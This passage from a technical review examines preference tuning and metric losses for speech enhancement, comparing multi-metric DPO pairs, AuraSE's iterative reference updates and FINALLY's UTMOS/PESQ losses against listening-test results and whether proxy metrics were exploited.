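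Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, required the winner of each pair to have the higher score on four metrics at once: DNSMOS, NISQA, SpeechBERTScore and speaker similarity. They also tuned on pairs chosen by one metric alone. These are the results for their flow-matching model:

| Pairs chosen by | DNSMOS OVRL | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
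|---|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 3.10 | 4.01 | 0.812 | 0.918 |
| DNSMOS | 3.18 | 4.21 | 0.815 | 0.918 |
| NISQA | 3.15 | 4.50 | 0.814 | 0.920 |
| speaker similarity | 3.09 | 4.10 | 0.810 | 0.921 |
| all four | 3.23 | 4.67 | 0.830 | 0.924 |

Choosing pairs on which all four metrics agreed worked best, even when measured by DNSMOS itself, possibly because metrics with different errors rarely agree on a wrong winner. Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining the metrics prevents reward hacking, but the table shows little reward hacking even when DNSMOS alone chose the pairs. None of the three held-out scores fell in that case, and in another of their models, SpeechBERTScore fell only slightly, from 0.829 to 0.820. The damage may have been so small because the pairs came from the untuned model and stayed the same throughout training. With GRPO, the enhancer keeps producing new outputs during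 training, and DNSMOS scores them all, including any that exploit its errors.

The choice of metric can matter more in other tasks. According to *Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026), when a system extracts one talker from a mixture, the metric used to rank the pairs can determine whether the result is balanced gains or collapse.

Every metric reported for the four-metric version was also used to select its training pairs, so the listening tests are the only independent evidence. Ten people, most of them speech researchers, rated each pair of recordings. The tuned models won up to 54.5 percent of the comparisons on audiobook speech and between 30.3 and 48.5 percent on singing. Zhang and colleagues count both results as improvements, but the singing results can be improvements only if many comparisons were ties. Listeners did not compare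 the four-metric version with the single-metric ones.

Using the clean recording as the winner failed in both studies. Li and colleagues found that it hardly changed the scores, probably because the original loss already trains the enhancer towards the clean speech. When Zhang and colleagues used clean recordings with DPO alone, the model collapsed, because it could lower the loss just by making all its other outputs extremely improbable.

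The newest variant replaces the pairs as the enhancer changes. In *AuraSE*, Shen, Qian and colleagues (2026) produce eight versions of each recording with different sampler settings and rank them by a reward that weights DNSMOS at 40 percent and WER, speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore at 20 percent each. After a number of updates, the current model generates new versions and becomes the new reference. This keeps the pairs up to date but weakens the safeguard, because the penalty now limits each round separately and the enhancer can still move far from where it started over many rounds. Shen and colleagues report that AuraSE scored best in a blind listening test on real recordings. The test ranks complete systems, and AuraSE also has a new network and receives a transcript of the speech, so the reward may account for only part of its lead.

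### UTMOS and PESQ as small parts of a loss

UTMOS is a neural network, so it can also supply gradients directly. Babaev, Tamogashev and colleagues (2024), in *FINALLY*, did this with an enhancer from Samsung that aims for studio quality. In the last of three training stages, they added UTMOS and a differentiable PESQ to a loss that already contained several discriminators and a comparison with the clean speech. Listeners rated 50 real recordings from interviews and other videos:

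| Last training stage | Listeners' MOS | UTMOS (trained) | WV-MOS | DNSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without UTMOS and PESQ | 4.59 ± 0.05 | 3.78 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| with UTMOS and PESQ | 4.63 ± 0.04 | 4.05 | 3.98 | 3.31 |

With the metric losses, UTMOS rose by 0.27. The two held-out predictors, WV-MOS and DNSMOS, hardly changed, and listeners' ratings rose by only 0.04, which is within the margin of error. The losses did no harm that listeners noticed, but most of the gain in UTMOS was inaudible. Adding the last stage itself, with its studio recordings and wider frequency range, had raised listeners' ratings from 4.30 to 4.59, while UTMOS fell slightly.

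The same researchers ran a listening test on VoiceBank-DEMAND that included MetricGAN+ and the unprocessed recordings:

| Recording | Listeners' MOS | PESQ | UTMOS | SI-SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy speech | 3.18 | 1.98 | 2.62 | 8.4 dB |
| MetricGAN+ | 3.75 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 8.6 dB |
| DEMUCS | 3.95 | 3.04 | 3.95 | 18.5 dB |
| DB-AIAT | 4.22 | 3.26 | 4.02 | 19.3 dB |
| FINALLY, 16 kHz version | 4.41 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 4.6 dB |
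| clean speech, 16 kHz | 4.26 | | 4.07 | |

MetricGAN+ was the lowest-rated enhancer in the test but still sounded clearly better than the noisy speech, so training on PESQ alone did not ruin its output on familiar material. FINALLY has the highest rating in the table, even though its SI-SDR is lower than that of the noisy speech, and its UTMOS is higher than that of the clean recordings. For Sheffield's CHiME-7 entry, a score above that of clean speech indicated metric error, but listeners also preferred FINALLY's output to the clean recordings.
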